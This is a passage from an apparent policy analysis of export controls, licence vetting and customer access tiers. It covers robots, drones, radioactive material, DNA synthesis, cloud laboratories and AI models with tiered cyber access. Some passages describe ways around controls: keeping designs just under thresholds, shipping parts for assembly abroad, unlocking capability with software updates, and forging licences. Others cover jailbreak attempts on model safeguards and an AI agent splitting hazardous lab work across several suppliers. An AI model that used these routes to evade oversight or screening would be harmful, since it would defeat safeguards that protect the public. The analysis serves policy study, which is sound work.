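The last item expressly includes AI model weights. Drones, road vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms are excluded. Robot vacuums and lawn mowers are included if they meet the definition, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

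The decision then depends on the robot's origin. A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it passes the domestic test of the Buy American Act, a procurement law. It must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65 percent of the cost of all its components, rising to 75 percent in 2029. (K&L Gates gives 70 percent for 2029, but the law firms that cite the regulation give 75.) A robot assembled in the United States from foreign parts can therefore fail the test (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026).

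Suppose a factory in Ohio builds a robot from components that cost $20,000, of which $12,000 is American. The domestic share is 60 percent, so the robot counts as foreign-produced. If the factory replaces $1,500 of Japanese parts with American ones at the same price, the share rises to 67.5 percent and the listing no longer covers the robot. It would cover a new model with the same mix of parts in 2029. Parts from allies do not count toward the domestic share, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), although defence procurement rules do count parts from certain treaty partners.

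The two lists overlap less than the headlines suggest. The table assumes that each machine has the sensors, software and network link in the American definition.

| Machine | China's hardware entry | New model under the US listing |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree B2 or similar, made in China | Licence needed | Barred without an approval |
| Small robot dog below every Chinese threshold, made in China | No licence | Barred without an approval |
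| Two-legged humanoid, made in China | No licence, unless it can join into a controlled robot | Barred without an approval |
| Wheeled warehouse robot, made in Germany | Outside China's rules | Barred without an approval |
| Fixed factory arm, made in China | No licence under this entry | Outside the listing |
| Quadruped made in the US, 70 percent American components | Outside China's rules | Outside the listing until 2029 |

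The FCC's restriction applies only to new models. According to the FCC's *FACT SHEET* (2026), shops may still import and sell models that the FCC had already approved, and owners may keep using them. The restriction also doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. In July, the House of Representatives passed a separate bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by "foreign adversaries", including China.

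A maker can ask the Department of War for a conditional approval, which takes a robot or a class of robots off the list. By 26 October, seven companies had received approval, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). They include Sweden's Husqvarna and South Korea's T-Robotics, and none is based in China.

### Security or protectionism

The security agencies based their case partly on past incidents, which K&L Gates lists. In early 2026 a vulnerability gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including their cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes. In September 2025 researchers published an attack on Unitree robots that could take over one machine and look for others nearby, raising the prospect of a hijacking that spreads from robot to robot. An April 2025 report described what may have been a pre-installed backdoor in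 foreign robot dogs. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had also urged three US agencies to examine Unitree over its links to institutions affiliated with the Chinese military.

China's foreign ministry replied that Washington was stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to SecurityWeek's *US Bans Foreign-Made Humanoid Robots, Targeting China Over National Security*. Some evidence from outside China supports the charge. Semafor reports that American robot makers had lobbied for months for action against popular Chinese machines, which were then used in the United States almost entirely for research and entertainment. A Morningstar analyst told SecurityWeek that the listing shields American developers from price competition. Applicants for conditional approval must also submit a plan to move manufacturing to the United States. The plan must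 include figures for hiring, investment and, as Sidley notes, square feet of factory space, none of which shows whether a robot has a backdoor.

The breadth of the listing adds to the suspicion. Erik Nieves, who runs the American firm Plus One Robotics, told Manufacturing Dive that he had expected restrictions on China but was surprised to see Japan, Germany and South Korea included. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars offered a narrower model. It applies to vehicles and parts with a link to China or Russia, and it phases in by model year.

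Supporters can answer some of these objections. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted by The Robot Report, said the administration seems to believe that the risk extends beyond individual firms. That explains why the listing does not name only Unitree, but not why it includes Germany. A better argument for covering every country is that a rule against China alone would encourage Chinese makers to move final assembly to a third country. The agencies also named dependence on foreign supply as a danger in its own right. If the aim is to reduce that dependence, it is reasonable to demand factory plans, and security policy becomes largely the same as industrial policy.

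The Foundation for American Innovation told researchers who feared losing their Unitree humanoids that a company or university may still import up to 4,000 units of each model for testing and development, an allowance it considers far too lenient. That is a large number, given that Unitree shipped somewhat more than 5,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported by SecurityWeek. The FCC has proposed cutting the allowance to 40. Members of the industry group MassRobotics were evenly split when it surveyed them about the ban, according to The Robot Report.

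The incidents are serious, but they support a different rule from the one the United States adopted. A cost test weighs parts by price. In the Ohio robot, a $50 foreign radio module accounts for 0.25% of the component cost, though it may be the part that lets an intruder in. An American robot with careless software passes, and so do foreign models already on sale, including any with the flaws the agencies described. If remote hijacking is the main worry, requiring tests of each robot's software and network links, wherever it was built, would address the problem more directly. The origin test is much better suited to reducing dependence on foreign factories.

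### Where thresholds break

#### Designing just below the line

Manufacturers can design products to stay just below a published threshold. DJI's Mavic 3, a popular camera drone, flies for up to 46 minutes. For drones with that endurance, whether the Wassenaar entry applies depends on how much wind they can withstand. DJI rates the Mavic 3 for winds of 12 metres per second (43.2 km/h), just under the entry's threshold of 46.3 km/h. It is not publicly known whether DJI chose that rating to stay below the threshold.

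A small design change can remove the need for a licence. A Chinese joint that produces 210 newton-metres and weighs 2 kilograms, for example, would deliver 105 newton-metres per kilogram and exceed both limits. If the maker added 200 grams to the casing, the figure would fall to about 95 and the joint would no longer need a licence, although it would be just as strong.

How the conditions combine matters as much as the numerical thresholds. The joint is not controlled because the entry requires both characteristics, so a maker can avoid control by avoiding either one. The American definition has the same weakness, since it excludes a robot whose radio link runs below 200 kilobits per second. Such a link would probably be too slow for good live video but could easily carry commands. China's entry for whole robots is harder to avoid because any one characteristic triggers control. If Unitree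 limited the B2 to 19 km/h, the robot would still be controlled because of its range.

As a further defence, China requires an exporter whose product is close to a threshold to declare on the customs form that the product is not controlled and to state its actual figures. If customs officers doubt the figures, they can hold the goods until they have an answer. HK01's *商務部、海關總署：對超硬材料相關物項實施出口管制* (2025) shows the same wording in earlier controls on synthetic diamond, from October 2025. The requirement can expose false declarations, but it can't stop the export of a robot that really does run at 19 km/h. It also gives the ministry a record of products clustering just below the threshold, which is useful if the ministry later wants to move it.

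#### Assembly after export

An exporter can also ship a controlled robot as uncontrolled parts for the buyer to assemble. The Chinese note on robots that can be joined or separated covers the simplest case, in which two exempt machines lock together into a controlled one. Kits of ordinary parts are harder to control, because the entry for joints covers only strong joints designed for controlled robots.

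Lian Jye Su of Omdia told AP that some Chinese makers may move their factories abroad to skirt the restrictions. For these companies, the technology entry probably matters more than the hardware thresholds, because a new factory in Malaysia, say, would need the company's designs for flexible joints and its motion-control methods, and sending them out of China would require a licence. A firm that recruits engineers abroad and develops the technology there does not need that licence.

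The American rule is harder to avoid through late assembly, because assembling foreign parts in the United States does not make them American. But it doesn't restrict the import of those parts. Sidley notes that an actuator or battery sold on its own is not covered, so up to about a third of a robot's component cost can be foreign without triggering the rule. A separate rule, in force since October, bars products that contain certain chips and other logic-bearing components from companies named on the Covered List. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC has blocked two products over components from a Huawei subsidiary. It also notes that exporters have no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban.

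#### Capability added by a software update

A software update may change a robot's abilities after export. Suppose a robot's motors can drive it at 24 km/h, but the maker's software limits it to 18 km/h. The robot leaves China without a licence, and an update then removes the limit. The announcement does not specify whether "maximum speed" means what the hardware can do or what the installed software allows. If it means the hardware, customs officers would have to test the motors rather than just read the data sheet.

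The update might need a Chinese licence, as software or technology specially designed for legged robots. That requirement would apply to the original maker, but not to the buyer's own engineers or a foreign developer who publishes a better walking program, because in those cases nothing would leave China. Open robot models that anyone can download make such outside upgrades easier every year. A navigation program written for both cars and robots might not need a licence either, since it may not count as "specially designed" for legged robots.

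The United States had the opposite problem. FCC rules already barred modifications to equipment on the Covered List, so adding foreign robots to the list would have blocked even security patches for those already in use. The same day it listed them, the FCC waived the ban until at least January 2029 for software updates that protect consumers. Hardware changes need a separate waiver, and the agency granted the first one for a robot in early November. These rules hold the maker of an approved robot responsible for its own changes, but they do little to control an owner who installs someone else's software.

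Updates can also let many individually harmless machines work as a group with greater capabilities. A hundred drones that each carry 5 kilograms can together carry the 500 kilograms in the missile regime's Category I, but the regime's limits apply to each drone separately, and each is far below them. Similarly, robot dogs that each stay below every Chinese threshold can later receive software to move as a group. The swarm technology item on the Chinese list may cover that software if it comes from China, but no entry on the list applies if the buyer writes it.

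## Vetting applicants and checking what they do with the goods

Officials have to assess the buyer of any machine that needs a licence under a control list, and check after export whether the buyer kept their promises. Auditors have examined many steps of the American system for dual-use exports, so its weaknesses are unusually well documented.

### One licence from application to closure

Suppose an American company wants to sell ten survey drones to a mapping firm in Central Asia. Each drone can fly for 70 minutes beyond its operator's sight, which puts it on the control list. The exporter classifies the drones itself, though it can ask for a ruling from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports.

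The exporter then looks for the buyer on government lists. The Entity List names parties that officials consider a threat to American security or foreign policy. The Unverified List names parties whose good faith officials could not confirm. If the mapping firm is on neither, the exporter applies for a licence, describing the drones, the firm and the intended use. The buyer normally signs a statement confirming these details. A front company would sign it too, so the statement is mainly useful later, as evidence that the buyer lied.

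The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) screens the parties to an export license application against an internal Watch List and sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department can recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, and a department that loses there can appeal to more senior officials. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

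The other departments don't always see what BIS knows about a buyer, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS writes background reports on some foreign buyers but keeps them on a classified site that few officials outside BIS can open. Energy Department staff said they didn't always know a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended denial just to start a formal dispute, because BIS shares more information during one.

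An approval usually comes with conditions. The mapping firm might have to promise not to resell the drones or take them abroad. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said those conditions either repeated the exporter's own assurances or concerned items and uses outside the application. The removals may have been harmless, but the Defense Department discovered them only while looking up precedents for new cases.

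After the drones arrive, BIS may carry out an end-use check. A specialist selects the shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits, looks for the drones and recommends one of three ratings:

- Favourable: the firm is using the drones as the licence allows, and BIS takes no further action.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of a breach, such as drones missing from the site. The specialist puts the firm on the Watch List and opens an investigative lead.
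- Unverified: the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the firm refused entry or had no office at its address. The specialist puts it on the Watch List and may nominate it for the Unverified List.

Advance notice makes the visit possible, but it also gives a dishonest buyer time to borrow the drones back.

If investigators find that the drones went to Russia, BIS can fine the exporter or bar it from exporting, and prosecutors can bring charges against anyone involved. Investigating and closing a case usually takes four to five years, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). Of the 290 cases that BIS opened on exports to Russia and Belarus during the period the auditors reviewed, seven had closed. American courts may have no power over a buyer abroad, in which case his main punishment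 is that he can no longer buy openly.

Officials rarely meet the buyer before they decide on an application. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 fiscal year, but only 54 took place before shipment, roughly one for every 560 applications. Nearly all vetting therefore relies on documents and databases.

### Lighter routes for trusted recipients

Many sales of listed goods skip this procedure. A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying if the item, destination and use meet published conditions. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers many listed items bound for about three dozen friendly countries. The buyer must first accept the conditions in writing. BIS trusts the destination country and does not review the sale in advance, so the exporter has to judge the customer.

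A validated end user is a company that the US government has vetted individually, so exporters can send it certain dual-use items without a licence for each shipment. The company has to accept visits from US officials. Under the export regulations, the interagency committee must be unanimous to admit a company but needs only a majority to remove one.

This is effectively an access tier, and it dates from 2007, long before AI companies began sorting customers by how much they trusted them. It saves a lot of work when one factory needs thousands of shipments a year. But a recipient who becomes dishonest after admission can keep receiving goods until someone notices.

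Trusted status can also end for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security removed three facilities in China from the programme at the end of 2025. The Bureau describes the earlier arrangements as a loophole that let chipmaking equipment reach Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants in China without a licence, but it does not accuse the plants of diverting anything. US policy on China had changed, and the plants had to apply for licences again. They kept the machines they already had, whereas a customer who loses an online account loses access to the service.

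### Fake companies and forged licences

Vetting is hard to judge until someone tries to cheat it. GAO has tried three times to cheat the vetting for radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the states that have taken over part of its authority license this material. They sort quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. A category 3 quantity can cause permanent injury after several hours of close contact. Terrorists could also put it in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

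| GAO report | Fake companies | Method | Result | What the regulators did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | Apply for licences from post office boxes | 1 licence; GAO withdrew the other application | Began visiting unknown applicants |
| 2016 | 3 | Apply for licences from empty rented premises | 1 licence; 2 applications failed after visits | Retrained inspectors and reviewed the guidance |
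| 2022 | 5 | Order with forged licences | 2 deliveries; 1 order blocked | Drafted a rule on checking licences, which the NRC did not approve |

In the first test, GAO investigators needed to leave their Washington office only for mail and some safety training. PBS (2007) reports that an NRC employee helped fill in the form. When an employee asked to speak to the applicant's boss, the investigator put the call on hold for two minutes and came back pretending to be the boss. The licence allowed the company to buy five industrial gauges. The investigators altered the licence and ordered 45, but never took delivery. When the second regulator announced a visit, they withdrew their application because they had no office to show.

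The Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting* quotes an NRC commissioner as saying, "We've fixed the problem." Applicants would now have to receive a visit or, in some cases, come to the NRC's offices.

GAO tested those visits for *Nuclear Security* (2016). It set up three companies that rented premises and deliberately left them empty, so a careful inspector should have turned them all down. One regulator asked for a state business licence that the investigators couldn't produce, and then couldn't confirm the work history they had invented for a safety officer. Another wanted to see everything in place before it issued a licence. At the third site, the official accepted promises about future staff and storage and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. The investigators used it to get a commitment from one seller, then altered it and got a commitment from another.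 Together, the two purchases would have reached category 2, which the company's licence didn't cover.

The regulator that was fooled had been rated satisfactory in every area of its latest performance review. One of the two that refused had recently been under special oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. Three visits are too few to conclude much more. Even if they had been chosen at random, two refusals would be compatible (at 95 percent confidence) with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent.

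For the third test GAO didn't apply for a licence. Its investigators forged licences from images they found online and set up five shell companies with websites, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two American sellers shipped category 3 quantities, which GAO refused on delivery. NRC rules let these sellers rely on a copy of the licence. Another order failed because someone recognised the forgery. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) probably describes the same case, in which a foreign seller contacted the state regulator, which alerted the FBI. No American rule required that seller to check, and it lost a sale by doing so.

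The remedy GAO had recommended in 2016 was to make sellers confirm category 3 licences with the regulator, as they already must for categories 1 and 2. NRC staff drafted a rule, but in March 2024 the commissioners could not reach a decision and the draft lapsed. GAO recorded no further action as of March 2026. The NRC has also postponed work on QR codes and other features that would make its licences harder to forge, and expects to finish testing them in early 2027.

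The NRC defends moving slowly by considering mainly deaths and injuries from radiation, which are unlikely soon after a dirty bomb made with category 3 material goes off. GAO also counts deaths during an evacuation and the cost of cleaning up. GAO has the better case on costs, since a 2019 accident at the University of Washington cost $156 million and involved less radioactive material than category 3.

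Licences for machines could fail in the same two ways. A drone dealer who accepts a photograph of an operating permit is as easy to fool as the sellers in 2022. Looking up the permit in the regulator's own register would make the dealer harder to fool. If small purchases get lighter checks, someone also has to add up each buyer's purchases across dealers. Otherwise, a buyer could get five robots from each of ten dealers without any of them knowing that the buyer had fifty.

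### What end-use checks have found

BIS carried out 1,033 end-use checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, according to GAO, and 1,840 in fiscal 2025. From 2013 to 2023, checks grew by 46 percent and applications by 53 percent. Over about the same period, the number of funded positions in the licensing arm rose from 217 to 218.

The 2026 audit is the best source on what these checks find. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, 676 of them mainly concerned diversion to Russia or Belarus. Officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Only the unfavourable checks, 6 percent of the total, found signs of a breach. The unverified checks, another 14 percent, were visits that officers could not complete, and those firms may have been smugglers, bankrupt or uncooperative. BIS counted both groups when it told the auditors that the checks were effective because nearly 20 percent had a result other than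 favourable.

The percentages don't show how common diversion is, because specialists choose shipments that look suspicious. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed all eight specialists responsible and found that they chose shipments in different ways. One searched transactions up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. Most did not say they used BIS's targeting guidelines, and one had never become familiar with them. Checks reached less than 1 percent of exported items, but BIS reasonably objected to this comparison because most American exports, such as farm goods, are not its concern.

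What happened after a bad result is harder to excuse. The auditors found that:

- specialists had opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks;
- 15 of the 94 unverified parties were missing from the Watch List, and specialists had added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them;
- one party took 706 days to reach the list;
- a company that had ignored BIS and had no premises at its supposed Hong Kong base never went forward for the Unverified List, although the officer had recommended it.

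BIS blamed staff turnover, weak oversight and the workload that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In those years it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten places abroad. By 2026 it had 25 officers and asked Congress for money to raise the number to more than 65 and hire 290 investigators, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Atlantic, puts the total at fewer than 200 special agents, with about a dozen overseas. The two overseas figures may count different jobs. More visits would help, but they would not by themselves ensure that anyone acts on the problems officers find.

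### Smuggled chips and parts in Russian drones

The largest American chip-smuggling case, worth $2.5 billion, involves Super Micro servers rather than loose chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to send the servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. In an earlier case, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner admitted their part in a scheme to export at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips.

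A suspected diverter can stay in business for a long time while officials investigate. American authorities began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024. NVIDIA stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add it to the Entity List until 17 months later, on 23 November 2026. Any other supplier that relied on the public list would have had no warning until then. RedState reported these dates, taking the earlier ones from the government's account.

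In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), Byrne and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, examined 27 Russian military systems, including the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone. They found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies. Only about 80 kinds were under American export controls. Much of the rest could have reached Russia legally without a licence before the 2022 restrictions, so a Western chip in a wrecked drone does not prove that anyone broke licensing rules.

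The United States and its allies responded in July 2023 by naming 38 kinds of goods for closer watch, and had extended the list to 50 by February 2024. Many are cheap, ordinary electronics that pass through several distributors. Civilian robots use many of the same kinds of parts, so checking the first buyer is of limited use to their makers, because the goods may be diverted two or three sales later.

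### What the cases can show about deterrence

BIS cites its penalties as evidence that firms now take the rules seriously. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In July 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that too many businesses used to treat export controls as a cost of doing business, but that this had changed dramatically (Mondaq, *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, 2026).

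Most of each total came from a single case. Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, BIS imposed just over $258 million in civil penalties, of which $252 million came from one settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. Large firms with assets and reputations in the United States have good reason to take these fines seriously, but a shell company in a third country can close and reopen under another name.

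The number of cases is no better as a measure, because it equals the number of violations multiplied by the share that investigators detect. If there are 1,000 violations and investigators detect 5 percent, there will be 50 cases. If the bureau then hires more people, detects 10 percent and deters 300 violations, there will be 70 cases. Violations have fallen by 30 percent, but anyone who looks only at cases will think smuggling is getting worse. Similarly, when overworked investigators detect a smaller share, cases can fall while violations rise.

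Smuggling cases show that a route existed, how it worked and roughly how long it stayed open. They can't show how many people used the route without being noticed, or how many considered it and decided against it, since successful deterrence leaves no case to study. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance. Checking a random sample of shipments would help, because the results could be used to estimate the rate of diversion. Repeated covert purchases would also test the sellers.

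Comparing agencies does not solve the problem. Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme of checks on arms exports, closed just under a third of its fiscal 2025 cases as unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This is several times the rate in the BIS checks on Russia and Belarus. Arms buyers may be less honest, the State Department may choose its targets better, or the two agencies may define "unfavourable" differently.

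Heavier penalties also do little about honest mistakes, such as a small robotics firm misreading a threshold. Advice would help such a firm more, but CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have risen.

### When the customer never holds the equipment

Everything above assumes that the customer receives something. In a growing part of biology and chemistry, customers don't need the machine because they can send a design or instructions to a company whose equipment does the work.

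DNA synthesis firms are the older example. A customer orders a genetic sequence over the internet and receives the DNA by post. Careful firms compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and also check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Three governments or blocs have moved towards making this standard, none of them very far:

- The United States attached screening to federal research money in a 2024 framework, under which funded researchers were to buy only from firms that screen. A presidential order of May 2025 told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline.
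- Britain published guidance in October 2024, which firms may follow or ignore.
- The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025, which need the approval of the European Parliament and member states.

A condition on research grants does not bind a buyer who spends private money, and when guidance is voluntary, firms can save money by not screening. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site. An outside firm then sees an order only if the machine reports it, though the machine could also screen orders itself.

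The nearest equivalent to GAO's tests suggests that screening was weak in practice. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that, with the FBI's knowledge, they had placed disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous virus with 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them. Screening software has improved since, but AI tools for designing proteins can also produce sequences that look unlike anything on a list, which makes it more important for suppliers to know the customer.

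In a cloud laboratory, the customer writes instructions, robots in the company's building carry out the experiment, and the customer receives data. Software can also write these instructions. Boiko and colleagues showed in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) that an AI agent could plan experiments and write commands for a cloud laboratory. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions, which Ginkgo's automated laboratory then ran.

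Existing controls mostly cover the supply of goods to a laboratory rather than their use by its customers. A DNA firm that receives an order from a cloud laboratory is dealing with a respectable company, and learns who is behind the order only if the laboratory says so. The United States put some laboratory equipment under export control in January 2025, but a person who uses such equipment remotely doesn't import it. None of the DNA measures listed above requires a cloud laboratory to vet its users, so any checks depend largely on the company's policy and on general laws about pathogens, sanctions and exports.

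Governments can regulate remote use. BIS did so in November 2026 with its rule on remote access to computing power, which the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule for laboratories could likewise control remote access to machines, but it would need different thresholds because the danger of an experiment has little to do with how much equipment it uses.

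An AI agent makes the identity check harder. The account may belong to a university while the instructions come from a model that one of its students has connected, or from someone who has stolen the password. The laboratory can't detect either by looking up the university. The agent can also divide a project among several laboratories faster than a person could, so that each sees only a harmless-looking part. The two category 3 purchases raised the same problem, and the laboratories have no shared register that would let them put the parts together. Sharing every customer's work would expose trade secrets, but laboratories could at least share the names of customers they have refused.

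In other respects a cloud laboratory has more control than a robot seller does. It sees each instruction before a machine carries it out, can stop the work halfway, and keeps the physical product unless it agrees to ship it. It therefore makes sense to run checks when a customer opens an account, when they request more hazardous work, and before material leaves the building. At each point, the laboratory could require a named person at a verified institution to take responsibility for what the agent does, and confirm this with the institution using contact details the laboratory found independently. AI companies have begun to vet customers for their most capable models in a similar way, but the laboratory still needs its own check because the next agent to send instructions may run on a model that anyone can download.

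## Access tiers for AI models

AI companies have developed customer vetting furthest in computer security, not robotics. A bank's security team and a criminal gang may both ask a model for code that exploits a known flaw in a program. The wording seldom reveals which of them is asking, so a supplier that judges by the request alone usually has to either refuse the security team or help the gang. With access tiers, the supplier can also use facts from outside the conversation, such as who the user is, which systems they are authorized to test and how well they protect their account.

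### One model, several levels of refusal

OpenAI's troubleshooting guide describes two points at which a request can fail. Software around the model screens the request and may block it, slow it down or send it to a different model. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. A supplier can relax the screening for one account without changing the model, but it usually has to train a more permissive version to reduce the model's own refusals.

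OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a demonstration attack on a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Under standard access, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers harmless help, such as a program that checks which version a site runs. For a vetted user, the same model writes the attack code. If that user asks to run the attack against a live web address, GPT-5.5 declines, but the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool. OpenAI says it trained that version mainly to be more permissive, not more capable.

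The example request doesn't prove that the user owns the web address. OpenAI relies on its earlier vetting and on the user's promise to test only systems they have permission to test.

In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised this vetting into two tiers of its security programme, Daybreak. Blue is for defensive work, and Red adds advanced work such as attacking a system with its owner's consent. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports how many of a set of sensitive requests the models completed:

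| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red only | 95% |

By this measure, someone wrongly admitted to Blue gets almost no extra help with advanced attacks, while someone wrongly admitted to Red gets a great deal. But OpenAI chose the requests and published the results itself. The figures also describe what customers get after approval, so they don't measure how often OpenAI approves the wrong person.

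### Daybreak in late 2026

What each tier unlocks depends on the model. This is a simplified version of the table that OpenAI publishes for customers:

| Model | Standard use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also holds Red | Fewer refusals |
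| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A Blue approval therefore becomes less useful as the models improve. A vetted analyst gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but has only ordinary access to GPT-6.2 Sol. This makes sense if the newer model could do more damage, and the same approach would be useful for any licence on fast-changing technology, because the issuer can revise what a clearance covers while the holder keeps the same clearance. The drawback is that honest defenders have to use an older model or apply for Red.

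#### Who qualifies

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme and prove their identity. Red is for businesses, though a few individuals hold it as an exception. Governments apply through a separate route.

OpenAI may ask about the applicant's security work and intended tasks. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cyber defence generally, so it is judging merit as well as honesty. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

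After approval, someone must still turn Daybreak on. If a company connects its own software to the models, an account owner enables Daybreak for a named project. In OpenAI's coding app, the user turns on a toggle that is off by default. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a program that omits the Daybreak setting gets standard safeguards, so an engineer who forgets the setting gets less access than was approved.

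#### Protecting the account

Anyone who steals a vetted account gets the access that came with it. OpenAI therefore requires individuals to register a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. It gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. Its account-security setting also disables passwords and text-message codes, which are easier to steal.

During registration, the key must send signed information about its model, and OpenAI checks that the secret inside cannot leave the device. Two models made by TrustKey do not qualify. A user who turns off the security setting can lose Daybreak approval and must verify their identity again to get it back. Someone who has lost every way of signing in can use a saved recovery key, but must wait 48 hours before finishing the recovery.

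OpenAI uses a different procedure for organisations. In May 2026 it let them simply declare that their sign-in system resisted phishing, which is weaker evidence than a signed message from a key. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from IP addresses the customer has registered.

The identity checks have failed at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told those users to apply again. It did not say in its notice how many accounts were affected. GAO found similar weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive material, though OpenAI could undo its mistake remotely.

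#### Customers whose use OpenAI cannot see

Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means OpenAI does not keep their requests or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder to notice misuse that only becomes clear over many requests. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which customers have to arrange separately. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber in a project with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing. The help pages mention this requirement but don't explain how Private Safety Processing works, so outsiders can't judge how much of the lost oversight it restores.

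Resale would create another blind spot, because OpenAI would know the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Daybreak customers may not resell access, pass on other people's requests or build it into a product for outside users. Companies that want to do any of this must apply to a separate partner programme.

### Anthropic's smaller circle

In spring 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, initially gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The company warned that the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. At the time, OpenAI was planning to vet thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

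Staff can examine 40 well-known organisations individually, and can probably telephone someone at each if an account behaves oddly, but they can't do that for thousands. However, a short list leaves out small companies and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software, and attackers can exploit flaws in their software too.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, alongside a new Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company and outside testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic expected someone eventually would, so it planned to detect successful attacks quickly and shut them down. To do this,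 it required 30-day retention of Fable customers' data. Some customers disliked this policy, but it avoided the blind spot that zero data retention creates.

### The licence order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, which used its power to require an exporter to get a licence for particular transactions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign staff at its own American offices.

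Anthropic replied that it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice. The Next Web (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, although the order was aimed at foreigners.

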